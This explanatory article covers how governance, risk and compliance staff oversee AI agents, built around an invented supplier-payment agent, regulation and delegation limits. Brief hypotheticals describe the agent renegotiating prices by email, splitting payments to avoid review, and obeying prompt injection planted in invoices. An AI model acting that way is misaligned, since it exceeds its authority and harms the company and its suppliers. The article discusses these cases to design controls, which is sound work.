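# How governance, risk and compliance staff oversee autonomous AI agents

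## Compliance functions and AI agents

Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) is the work of setting an organisation's internal rules, judging what could go wrong, and checking that the organisation obeys the law. Large companies and public bodies have departments for this work, which now also supervise AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside the software. These agents pay suppliers, change records and write to customers, and GRC staff have to keep that activity lawful and within limits.

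Governance is the set of structures and processes through which a board directs and oversees an organisation. Risk management means identifying what could keep the organisation from its objectives and acting on it. Compliance means following the law and the organisation's own policies.

Governance, risk management and compliance developed separately, mostly in response to scandals. Corporate scandals in the United States in the 1970s led the main American accounting associations to found the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which published standards for controls over financial accounting. British scandals in the 1990s led to the Turnbull Report on internal control, and the collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies meeting these demands noticed how much the three jobs overlapped and began to combine them during the 2000s. Scott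 Mitchell, founder of the Open Compliance and Ethics Group, put the combined term "governance, risk and compliance" into print in a 2007 academic paper.

### The three lines model

GRC staff mostly do not run the business they check. This split is usually explained with the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. In the institute's 2020 position paper, the first line is the managers and staff who deliver an organisation's products and services, including the back office. They are responsible for the risks of that work. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance, information security and quality, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and answers to the board, which keeps it independent of management. In a payments department, for example,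 the clerks and their manager are the first line, the compliance officer who tests whether they follow the rules is in the second, and the auditor who checks whether those tests are sound is in the third.

These are roles, though, and one person can hold several. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer from the same year, counts compliance or risk staff who set limits and design controls as doing management's work, whatever their job title. An article with the same title on the banking website banking.vision describes a project in which the second line had taken over operational controls. The first line came to rely on the second line's approvals and eventually no longer saw itself as fully responsible for the quality of its own data. It took a workshop to restore the roles. A company that asks its compliance officers to approve an agent's actions one at a time runs the same risk.

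The IIA replaced its position paper on the Three Lines Model with a new text on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new text keeps the core structure and adds more on accountability, independence and coordination. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management writer Norman Marks credits it with presenting the second line as a source of support and expertise, though the IIA was already using those words in 2020. He is less satisfied with its definition of the second line, which he finds so wide that an information security team or a finance department falls into both the first line and the second. The 2013 version gave examples of second-line functions, such as financial control, security and inspection, but the new one gives none. Marks's complaint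 has some force for AI agents, since the technical team that builds an agent's safeguards may be the only team able to monitor them.

### The monitoring cycle

Compliance monitoring traditionally runs in a cycle from a legal duty to a report and back. For example, a hypothetical company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a day and currently employs clerks to pay them.

The cycle starts with an *obligation*. For example, sanctions law forbids the company to pay anyone on a government list. Compliance staff turn this into a *policy*, an internal rule that a clerk can follow, such as requiring that a new supplier's name be checked against the list before anyone pays it. A written rule can't block a payment by itself, so the company adds a *control*, which in the IIA's usage is any action that management, the board or others take to manage a risk. In this example, the payment software holds a supplier's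 first payment until a clerk records that the name has been checked.

Someone then has to check whether the control works, and two common ways to do so are samples and alerts. For a *sample*, a compliance officer selects, for instance, 60 first payments from the past quarter and asks for evidence that each was checked. For an *alert*, software looks at every payment and flags those that fit a suspicious pattern, such as two equal payments to one supplier in the same week, and the officer reviews only those. Alerts have become more common. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) notes in *Unpicking the Three Lines* that second-line compliance checks are now often automatic and continuous, running alongside the first line's own work.

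Suppose three of the sixty payments have no recorded check. The officer records this as a *finding*, noting what happened, how serious it is and, if possible, why. Perhaps the clerks assumed that an old supplier trading under a new name did not count as new. The *remedy* has to deal with both the cases and the cause. Someone checks the three suppliers now, and someone else rewrites the rule so that a change of name triggers a fresh check. The payments manager is responsible for this work and gets a deadline for it. The final step is a *report* to senior management and the board, and to a regulator if the law requires it. The board may change the policy in response, which starts the cycle again.

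The division of labour follows the three lines. In the arrangement agreed at the banking.vision workshop, specialist departments run the first controls, compliance sets the standards and spot-checks the areas of greatest risk, and internal audit later examines the design and effectiveness of the whole. The cycle assumes that people do the work at a human pace, following a documented process, and agents strain that assumption.

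### What an AI agent is

In this example, the same invented company hands its supplier payments to an AI agent, which handles all 2,000 invoices a day. The agent reads contracts, edits supplier records, sends email and releases payments. Each invoice leads to one payment, and 0.5% of payments, or ten a day, are wrong. An error can be a wrong amount, a wrong account, a duplicate payment, or payment of a bill the company did not owe. The error rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and has not been measured on a real system.

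Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that no single definition of an agent is generally accepted. Its list of an agent's parts is more useful than any definition. The central part is the *model*, usually a large language model, which interprets input and produces the next step. *Instructions* in ordinary language set out the model's role and what it must not do; for the payment agent, they might run to several pages on contract terms and due dates. *Memory* holds information from earlier work, such as a note that one supplier always bills in two parts. *Tools* connect the model, which could otherwise only produce text, to other systems, so that it can open the contract archive, write to the supplier database, send a message or instruct the bank.

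For example, when an invoice arrives, the model plans to find the contract, compare the price, confirm the bank account and pay. It calls the first tool and uses the result to choose the next step. If the price does not match, the agent changes the plan and may search for an amendment to the contract or email the supplier. It continues until it has paid the invoice or given up. IMDA also lists the *protocols* agents use to communicate with tools and with one another, since companies often have several specialised agents work together, each with its own tools and permissions.

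Two further parts, controls and logs, are there for safety, and GRC staff deal with them most. Access controls limit what an agent can see, use or change. Guardrails run checks before, during or after an action and can catch an unsafe instruction or a breach of policy. Human approvals are controls that make the agent wait for a person. Logs record the agent's actions, decisions and interactions so that someone can monitor it and later work out what went wrong.

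An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in its tools. When a supplier writes to announce a new bank account, a chatbot can summarise the company's policy on such changes or draft a reply, and a person does the rest. A fixed automated workflow, such as the payment software companies have used for decades, compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file and always sends the invoice to a clerk if they differ, because a programmer wrote that rule. Nobody specifies in advance which steps an agent will take. It might read the supplier's letter, look for a confirmation in the contract file, update the record and pay, or it might write back with a question.

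IMDA observes that most agents inside companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with free choice. The payment agent could well be one, since a fixed rule might block any payment to a listed name while the model handles everything else. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, the self-regulatory body of the American securities industry, defines agents as systems that complete tasks "without human intervention" and without predefined rules. Taken literally, this definition covers only the most autonomous agents, but the article adds that agents work under varying degrees of oversight. The mix of rules and free choice does not change a firm's legal duties. Ruppert reminds firms that FINRA's rules and the securities laws still apply when they use generative AI.

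Estimates of how many organisations run agents depend on which organisations are surveyed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The respondents' organisations probably use AI more than most. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, whereas the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey in which between 17% and 20% of American businesses used any AI.

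Adoption looks more modest in a central-bank survey of some 7,000 French firms. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year. A quarter of those had more specialised tools, a category that includes both AI agents and coding tools. That is about 17% of all firms of this size, and the share with agents alone is presumably lower. Paying suppliers is not the typical use either, as only about 13% of the French firms using AI named accounting or financial management as their main area for it.

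### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents made from the same parts can pose very different risks, and IMDA gives two reasons. The first is the *action-space*, the set of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Some tools work only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't affect other systems. Others reach the organisation's internal systems, or outside services such as a bank. The action-space also depends on whether the agent can only read from a system or can write to it as well. The payment agent can only read contracts, but it can write to the supplier database and send emails and payments outside the company. A computer-use agent has a wider action-space still, because it operates a screen, mouse and keyboard and so can do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer.

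The other reason is *autonomy*, the extent to which the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. This depends partly on how closely people are involved and partly on the agent's instructions. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer choices to make than one told to use its judgement. Autonomy and action-space vary independently. A research assistant that freely searches public documents has plenty of autonomy but can do very little damage, while an agent able to empty the company's bank account might need a signature for every transfer. Removing a tool shrinks the action-space, while requiring an approval reduces autonomy without changing the tools.

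IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, drawing on work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The last column applies them to the invented payment agent.

| Level | When a person must approve | The payment agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Staff approve each email, record change and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | Staff approve record changes and payments, but routine emails go out unapproved |
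| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures only | Staff approve payments above a set amount and deal with invoices the agent could not process |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit the work afterwards | Staff look at the logs after the money has gone |

The agent has the same tools in all four rows, but the
amount of its work that a person sees before it takes effect varies. At the first two levels, staff must approve 2,000 payments a day, including the ten wrong ones. At the third, a wrong payment below the set amount goes out without review. At the fourth, all ten wrong payments go out without review. Many organisations will sort an agent's actions into tiers of permission instead of choosing one level for everything it does.

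## How overseeing agents differs from monitoring compliance

The monitoring cycle finds mistakes after they happen. When an agent pays suppliers without waiting for approval, compliance staff can still draw samples, read alerts and set deadlines for fixes, but only after the money has gone out. Whether this is good enough depends on assumptions built into the cycle, and agents weaken some of them more than others.

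### What checking afterwards assumes

The argument that after-the-fact monitoring is not enough goes like this:

1. Checking conduct afterwards protects an organisation only if harm builds slowly or the organisation can reverse it.
2. The checker compares a record with a rule, so someone must have been able to list in advance what staff may and may not do.
3. A lasting remedy depends on knowing the cause, and the checker usually learns the cause by asking the person responsible.
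4. Agents can cause harm quickly and irreversibly, do things nobody thought to list, and give unreliable reasons for what they did.
5. Checking afterwards is therefore not enough for agents.

The payment agent pays as many invoices a day as the clerks did, so at the same error rate money goes astray no faster than before. But the agent's errors can be linked, because a single agent handles every invoice. A clerk who misreads a discount clause gets it wrong only on her own share of the invoices, and a colleague may notice. A bad change to the agent's instructions on Monday morning could increase wrong payments from ten a day to several hundred by the evening.

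Some payments are easier to reverse than others. If an agent pays a regular supplier twice, the company can deduct the extra amount from the next bill. If it pays a fraudster who sent in "new" bank details, the money will probably be gone long before a quarterly check. IMDA counts payments as irreversible actions, along with sent messages and permanent deletions. That is a sensible default, though it is too pessimistic about duplicate payments to regular suppliers.

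Samples also find few individual errors. In a quarter with 65 working days, 650 of 130,000 payments are wrong. A random sample of 60 payments contains 0.3 wrong ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%. The arithmetic was the same for the clerks, but compliance officers used samples to test whether a control worked and trusted the people doing the job to notice most of the mistakes. When an agent replaces those people, there may be nobody left who would notice.

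Some compliance rules work as well for agents as for people, but others don't. A ban on paying anyone on a sanctions list applies however the agent arrived at the payment, and software can check every payment against the list. Rules about how to do the work are less reliable because they were written for human clerks. Suppose the price on an invoice is higher than the price in the contract. The agent emails the supplier, accepts the higher price, treats the reply as a contract amendment and pays the invoice, which now matches and passes every check. No rule forbade the email because any clerk would already know that payments staff do not renegotiate contracts.

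Ruppert says that agents in general lack this kind of tacit knowledge. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the regulator's 2026 oversight report, lists among the risks that agents may exceed the authority their user actually gave or meant to give. The company can close this gap by adding a rule against renegotiating by email, but it won't know how many other gaps there are.

The officer in the earlier example asked the clerks for their reasons and learned that they had not counted a renamed supplier as new. An agent will answer the same question fluently, but its answer may not describe what produced the payment. FINRA warns that long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. But an agent can leave a record of its instructions, inputs, tool calls and outputs that is more complete than anything a clerk could recall three months later. How much harder an agent's payment is to explain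 than a clerk's depends largely on which of these records the company has kept.

The argument that overseeing agents differs from monitoring compliance holds best when an agent does something that the rules allow but no sensible employee would do. It is weakest for errors the company can reverse and for rules that software can test.

### Pre-trade checks and the Knight Capital failure

A sceptic could accept all this but say it is not new. Companies have let software commit their money for decades, and regulators in some industries stopped relying on later checks long ago. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) similarly argues that bank examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

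Securities trading offers the best evidence for the sceptic. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers and dealers with direct access to the markets. They must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Reporting such orders afterwards does not satisfy the rule. The firm must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

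The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order, describes a firm that fell short of the rule. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned the old code on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the old code that an order was complete, without retesting the code.

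When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and kept trading after they were filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

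Knight did have monitoring. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the old code, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alarm and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. Technicians then tried to fix the fault while the system was live by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

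Knight's compliance department had led an assessment of the firm's controls when the rule came into force, and the participants concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or merely to note that it existed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

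Much of this applies to the payment agent. It needs a control that can block payments, not just record them, at the point where instructions leave for the bank. Because small payments add up, the company needs a cap on the daily total as well as on each payment, and a check for duplicates. Staff need to know in advance when to disconnect the agent, ideally without waiting to understand what has gone wrong. A compliance officer reviewing the agent should start from what it could do wrong and look for the missing control. Knight's reviewers missed the router because they went down the list of existing controls.

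Other parts of the lesson transfer less well to agents. Price, size and capital are numbers, so a programmer can write a limit for each. Such limits would catch some of the agent's ten daily errors, such as a duplicate or an absurd amount. They would not stop a payment of ordinary size to a familiar supplier for a bill the company did not owe. Testing also proves less. The fault in Knight's old code was repeatable, and the SEC thought that a retest in 2005 could have exposed it. An agent may treat the same invoice differently on two days, so one successful test is weak evidence about the next run.

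The company has one advantage over Knight because its agent acts far more slowly. Knight's router produced about 1,500 trades a second, whereas 2,000 payments spread over an eight-hour day come to one every 14 seconds. If someone notices the bad payments, they have some chance of stopping the agent after a handful.

The sceptic is therefore right about at least the first part of the remedy, which is to check actions automatically before they are executed. Such checks are well understood, and a company that gives an agent access to its bank account without them has ignored the lesson of Knight's $460 million loss. But the checks can't catch an action that is wrong without breaking any limit, so somebody has to use judgement to identify those.

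### Who watches, and from where

Not everyone who exercises that judgement has to watch payments as they happen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a company needs to do more than name a reviewer.

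The framework has at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, someone watches individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. For example, a member of the payments team might hold back a suspicious transfer by the payment agent. In *systemic oversight*, people review many cases together and change the system or how people work with it. For example, the technical team might see errors double after a model update and restore the old version. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties.

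The paper's worked examples show more clearly what a compliance officer does. In one, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager can ignore a doubtful score, and a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. The compliance officer decides whether the problems they report amount to unfair treatment, and can warn the others, stop the scoring system and suggest a remedy. In an example from air traffic control, compliance staff can demand evidence, order corrections, and approve or suspend systems and people.

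That is much more authority than writing up a finding and setting a deadline. Compliance officers use it to oversee the whole system, based on reports, logs and incidents, rather than to approve each output. Gaube and colleagues' definition has compliance officers monitoring the task in real time, but in their examples the officers mostly work from other people's reports or routine audits. The examples seem the better guide, since approving single payments is first-line work.

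The three layers do not exactly match the three lines model either. In the air traffic example, audit teams sit in the same layer as compliance officers, so a company borrowing the framework would need to separate internal audit again. It should also treat the examples as illustrations, since Gaube and colleagues wrote them to try out their template and did not measure whether the template prevents harm. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact, and that such systems may also need limits built in before anyone switches them on.

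IMDA's illustration divides an organisation's duties for an agent among four groups, none of which is a compliance team. Senior decision makers set goals, permitted uses and the approach to risk. Cybersecurity teams set security safeguards and test for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. Product teams build and test the agent, then monitor it after launch. They know the agent best but also have the most reason to judge it favourably.

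IMDA offers the four groups as an illustration and notes that organisations differ, so they should not be read as advice to leave compliance out. In its case study from PwC Singapore, where agents draft sections of internal reports, a technology risk team helps assess compliance questions and advises on controls. The team's role is only advisory, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use. Compliance staff in a similar position could warn against an agent but might not be able to stop it. A company that copied the illustration uncritically might find that nobody outside the product team could stop an agent.

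### Effective challenge and the American rules

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) uses the term *effective challenge* to mean critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring in use. These experts need enough knowledge to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

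All these conditions matter for the payment agent, and it is easy to meet one and miss another. The engineer who built it understands the test results but is judging her own work. A compliance officer is independent of the engineers but may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. A consultant might be both expert and independent and still have the report ignored. Under the guidance, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, and effective challenge is not tied to a particular department.

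However, SR 26-2 does not formally apply to agents. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, such as a bank's old payment software, because it does not use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates.

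The same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance does not cover, so the bank remains responsible for tools under either exclusion. The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it does cover, but regulators can still act against breaches of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, supports removing a framework that did not fit AI but objects to the lack of a replacement. It predicts that examiners will ask for effective challenge of agents anyway. By June, questions about AI had at least become part of routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

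According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. There was no public sign of that request by early December 2026. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded agents from their guidance that year.

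The OCC has since filled part of the gap on its own. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for its bank examiners, and "super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure could have worse consequences. On this view, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

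According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not change banks' legal duties. It does recognise that these systems' complexity, opacity, speed and ability to act can make it harder to tell how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or detect a breach. These are much the same difficulties as in the argument against checking afterwards. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but they can now see what their examiners may ask.

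FINRA's existing rules already cover agents. Under Rule 3110, a securities firm must have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, whether clerks, fixed software or agents do the work. FINRA adds that agents may need their own supervisory processes, specific to their type and scope. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent does. For generative AI in general, it also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when.

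These are suggestions, and Ruppert's article on agents likewise creates no new requirements. Neither the banking regulators nor FINRA has prescribed a set of controls for agents, so each firm has to design its own and be ready to defend them. Compliance officers may also have to oversee agents that take over some of their own work. Ruppert says securities firms are beginning to explore agents that monitor trading and money-laundering alerts, which until now has been a typical second-line task.

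The table compares the two kinds of work, using the supplier payments example. A company with an agent needs both, because the sanctions rule and the quarterly sample are still useful.

| | Monitoring compliance | Overseeing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether staff follow written rules and controls work | Whether the agent stays within the law and its authority, including where no rule describes what it did |
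| Timing | After the payment, by sample or alert | Before payments that are hard to reverse, during the day for totals and odd patterns, and afterwards for the rest |
| Evidence | Forms, approvals and interviews with clerks | Traces, test results, and the versions of the model and instructions in use |
| Unit of review | One payment or one control | The whole run from invoice to payment, and patterns across many runs |
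| Remedy | Correct the payment, rewrite the rule, retrain the clerks | Stop the agent, recover the money, remove a tool or change the instructions, then test again |

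## Deciding what an agent may do alone

Before anyone can oversee the payment agent, the company has to decide which payments the agent may release without approval. *Delegation* means giving someone else the authority to act on one's behalf. The company delegates to the agent whenever it connects a tool or grants a permission, even if nobody records this as a decision. The *delegation boundary* separates what an agent may do alone from what it may do only with approval and what it may not do at all. In the three lines model, the payments manager would normally propose the boundary because she owns the risk, and compliance staff would challenge it.

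### Authority and accountability

Suppose the payments manager lets a clerk release invoices of up to €1,000. The manager still has to answer for what happens to the money, but so does the clerk, who could lose her job over a careless payment. An agent can't share accountability in this way. The company can switch it off, but that repays nothing, so accountability falls entirely on people. IMDA places it with the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who oversee the agent, and warns that it can become diffuse when many parties are involved. Naming one person to answer for each agent's boundary prevents some of this.

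A company remains accountable for an agent it buys from a vendor. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The guidelines cover all AI technologies and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS intends to consult the sector in 2027 on what else would be useful for agents, so more specific guidance may follow. IMDA's framework is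 non-binding, as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out, so a company with good reasons can draw its boundary differently.

### What to weigh

IMDA judges the risk of delegating a task by how severe and how likely a mistake would be. Severity depends on how much error the work can tolerate. Payments tolerate less error than summaries of internal meetings, because a flawed payment loses money and a flawed summary wastes someone's time. Severity also increases if other business processes depend on what the agent does.

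*Reversibility* is easy to misjudge because undoing an action may not undo its consequences. If an agent enters a wrong account number in the supplier database, someone can restore the old one, but that will not bring back money the agent has already sent to the wrong account. IMDA makes a similar point about changes that trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The company should therefore ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action, and how quickly it would have to notice the mistake.

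Access to *sensitive data* adds risk even if the agent only reads. The supplier database may hold the home addresses and bank details of sole traders, and an agent with lasting memory can carry them from one task into another. *Exposure to outside systems* makes mistakes more harmful and more likely, because the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them, and outsiders can use the connection to influence the agent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an instruction in an invoice to pay a different account. The payment agent reads documents from outside the company all day, so it can't avoid this risk.

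Mistakes also become more likely with greater *task complexity*, which depends on the number of steps and how much analysis each one needs. For example, working out a volume discount from a contract and two amendments is more complex than comparing an invoice with a fixed price list. Autonomy adds to the risk of mistakes because an agent that chooses its own procedure is less predictable.

Finally, the company has to consider whether a person could realistically review the step. A reviewer can compare two account numbers in a minute, but checking an agent's reading of forty contracts takes much longer, and her approval will mean little if the company gives her only a minute to do it. If no one can realistically review the step, the company must either let the agent act alone or not give it the task.

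Averaging these factors into a single score would be a mistake. For example, deleting the archive of old contracts is a simple, internal, one-step task, but few companies should let an agent do it alone.

### How three companies drew the line

IMDA's framework includes case studies from companies that have set limits on what an agent may do alone. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, assigned all of its internal IT requests to an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

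| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs |
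| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. This is evidence that a company can run on such tiers, but Dayos reported no error rates, so we can't tell whether it put every ticket in the right tier.

The first tier is the most debatable. Dayos regards every action in it as reversible, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't recover the files the impostor has already copied. Requiring the user's confirmation doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. Access requests have a similar weakness, and it is not obvious how they differ from the permission changes Dayos withholds from the agent.

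MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, classifies agents rather than tasks, using five levels of agency based on factors such as their permissions, actions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those higher up go to the company's enterprise architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces policy while an agent runs, and wants this in place before it enables those levels. By default, it also confines agents that come with purchased software to the vendor's own system, since vendors may not have tested their agents across systems.

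Sorting agents means that compliance staff in a very large company don't have to classify every kind of action. But a single agent may do both harmless and dangerous things. The payment agent would be assigned a high level because it can make payments, although much of its work is only reading contracts. A company could combine the two methods, using levels like MSD's to decide how closely to examine an agent before launch and tiers like Dayos's to decide what it may do afterwards.

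Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, gives its agent no authority to make decisions. The agent helps relationship managers and compliance staff write source-of-wealth memos, which explain where a client's money came from. It reads tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then drafts the memo according to internal guidelines. It starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and it can't accept a client or make decisions about credit or risk. People review its work at critical points, including after it has assessed the financial documents, and validate the result.

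An agent without decision authority can still influence decisions. If its draft leaves out a property sale that does not fit the client's account of their wealth, the reviewer may never think to ask about it. The bank has prevented the agent from acting on its own mistakes, but catching them still depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the documents.

### A review threshold for payments

For payments, a company can calculate part of the boundary, because it can express both the harm and the cost of review in euros. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile when

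error rate × detection rate × unrecoverable loss > cost of review.

The error rate is the share of payments that are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches. The unrecoverable loss is what a wrong payment costs the company after any recovery. Multiplying the three gives the average loss that one review prevents.

The payment agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, a rate the company could estimate by planting known errors among real payments, and each review costs €5 of staff time. Both figures are assumptions. The loss at which review breaks even is then

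€5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6) = €5 ÷ 0.003 ≈ €1,667.

Reviewing all of a day's 2,000 payments would cost €10,000 and catch six of the ten wrong ones, or about €1,667 per error caught.

This threshold applies to the amount the company would lose, which can be less than the invoice amount. If the company usually recovers 75% of the money it wrongly pays to regular suppliers, a wrong payment has to reach about €6,667 before the company loses €1,667. If it recovers nothing from a fraudster, a payment of €1,667 is enough. Error rates also differ between kinds of payment. If 5% of payments to recently changed bank accounts are wrong, the threshold falls to €167, and the company should review nearly all of them. Separate limits for different kinds of payment therefore make sense.

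If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the formula doubles the threshold to €3,333, because each review prevents half as much loss. The arithmetic is right, but missing more errors would be a strange reason to let the agent pay larger sums alone. The company would do better to improve the review or find a cheaper control. For example, software that looks for duplicates costs almost nothing per payment and can check all 2,000.

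### Where the formula fails

The formula includes only the company's own losses. Suppose the agent wrongly marks a sole trader as a likely fraudster and suspends her payments. The company keeps its money for longer, but she may be unable to pay her rent. A low cost to the company does not justify letting the agent make such a decision alone, and the law also requires a person to make some decisions about individuals.

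The break-even threshold doesn't apply to actions the law bans. Paying €40 to a supplier on the sanctions list is unlawful, even though the amount is far below the threshold. Human review would be a poor main control here, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses the rest. The automatic check against the list should block every match, and a person should then decide whether the supplier is the one listed or only has the same name.

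The formula also treats errors as unrelated, although one bad instruction can affect hundreds of payments. If the agent overpays 300 invoices by €400 each in a day, no single loss comes near the threshold, but the total is €120,000. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

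Reviewing random samples is a cheap way to notice repeated errors. If 300 of 2,000 payments are wrong, reviewing 20 a day costs €100 and has about an 85% chance of catching at least one error. That figure assumes the reviewer's misses are independent, so the chance is probably lower when the errors are all alike. Small samples rarely find isolated errors, but they can show that errors have suddenly become common.

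A fixed limit also gives people a reason to split payments. A dishonest supplier who learns that nobody reviews payments below €1,667 can bill €6,000 as four invoices of €1,500. The agent could even split payments without being told to, if its goal is to pay on time and smaller payments go through faster. To prevent this, the company can apply the limit to the total a supplier receives over, say, 30 days. Large regular suppliers would constantly exceed that limit, so for them it is better to compare the total with the amount expected under the contract.

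### Enforced limits and prompted limits

The company can write the €1,667 limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the payment tool. If the limit is in the instructions, the model processes it as text alongside everything else it reads, including emails from suppliers. The model may lose track of the limit during a long task, misjudge whether it applies, or follow an injected message claiming that the finance director has raised it. If the limit is built into the tool, the software rejects any payment above it, regardless of the model's output. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits built into tools, especially for higher-risk actions, and adds that written safeguards tend to vary from one user to another.

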